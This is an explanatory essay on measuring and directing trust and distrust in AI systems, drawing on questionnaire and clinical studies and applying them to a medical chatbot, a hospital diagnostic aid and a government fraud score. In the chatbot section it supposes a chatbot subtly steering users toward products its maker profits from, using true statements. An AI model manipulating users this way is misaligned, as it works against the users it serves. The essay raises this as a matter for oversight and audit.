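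Jian and colleagues had found an almost perfect negative correlation between trust and distrust, about −0.95. Scharowski and colleagues found −0.70, which leaves some room for the two to vary separately. Distrust was also more closely related to negative feelings than trust was, and trust was more closely related to positive ones. However, even the two-factor model missed one of the researchers' own targets for a good fit. They recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust, because reversing the negative items and averaging all 12 would hide any real difference between them.

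Separate scores still don't show what people distrust, or why. The chatbot that got its sums wrong averaged 4.81 out of 7 for distrust, compared with 2.31 for the one that got them right. Nobody had reason to think that the inaccurate chatbot's makers didn't care about people's interests, so this "distrust" was probably in large part a judgment that the chatbot was useless. To find out whether people think someone is failing them, researchers have to ask about the developer or the hospital by name.

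Observing people's behaviour is an imperfect substitute for asking whether they trust an AI. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, people reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Among the dermatologists Küper studied, trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far they followed the advice. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* proposes also measuring where people look. This could show whether they are checking, but people may look closely at something because it is hard to make out rather than because they distrust it.

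### A chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice can doubt the chatbot's answers or the company's motives. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) treat the assistant and its developer as separate targets of trust, and ask whether each is competent and whether its aims fit the user's. They worked for Google, which makes such assistants, but the distinction is also useful to Google's critics.

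If a user worries that the chatbot gets medical facts wrong, good results on similar questions should end that worry, as long as they come from the version she is using. If she suspects that the company steers her towards products it profits from, accuracy isn't enough to rule that out, because the chatbot could steer her with true statements. Manzini and colleagues would look for evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight. Here that might mean a binding rule against paid recommendations and an independent auditor with access to the company's records.

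In the meantime, the user should open the sources the chatbot cites, since the 46 physicians' results suggest that the mere presence of a citation is dangerously reassuring. She can keep using the chatbot for tasks where she would easily notice an error, and leave out details she wouldn't want the company to have. She can also refuse to use it, usually without losing much, unless her employer requires it.

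### A hospital's diagnostic aid

A radiologist mostly needs to know whether the program is reliable on the scans in front of her. It is appropriate to distrust the hospital if it bought the program without testing it on its own patients or if it ignores reports of errors, and to distrust the supplier if it hid weaknesses it knew about.

Doubts about the program should end when the hospital has compared it with its own doctors on recent local scans, published the errors for different groups of patients, and repeated the comparison after any important change to the program or the scanners. Doubts about the hospital should end when staff can see that it investigates the errors they report. The radiologist does not need to understand how the program works in either case.

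Until then she should check its advice, but this is hard. The program's answer may sway her if she sees it first, as the suggestions swayed Dratsch's radiologists, but if she answers first, she may cling to her own answer, as the physicians in *RareLens* perhaps did. Sending disagreements to a second reader avoids relying on her to judge her own case. A patient can ask whether a doctor also reads the scan and what happens when the doctor and the program disagree. If the patient gets good answers and the program has done well in tests, refusing it would probably do the patient more harm than good.

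### A government risk score

When an agency scores claimants for fraud, distrust should mainly be directed at the agency, because it chose to use the score, set the cut-off and decided what happens to people above it. The supplier may share the blame if it tested the model badly. The model can be inaccurate too, but if claimants complain only about the model, the agency may replace it and change nothing else.

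A claimant would have better reason to trust the agency if it checked each case before stopping any money, gave reasons, published its errors for different groups, and corrected the process when appeals revealed a fault. An independent inspector should confirm this for long enough to include some difficult cases. An accuracy figure should not end her distrust, because even an accurate score can send people into an unfair procedure. Paaßen and colleagues argue that distrust may be necessary for building meaningful trust. It can be necessary here if the agency learns from claimants' objections what it has to put right.

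Refusing the score would usually mean giving up the benefit, so the claimant's best course is to apply, keep copies of everything and contest a bad decision. European data protection law helps in some cases, because it restricts important decisions that rest solely on automated processing. She can ask what information the agency used and whether a person reviewed the decision. An advice centre or a claimants' group can compare her case with others and find patterns she couldn't see alone. They can also press for rules that her own appeal can't secure, such as a ban on stopping payments before an official has heard the claimant's side.
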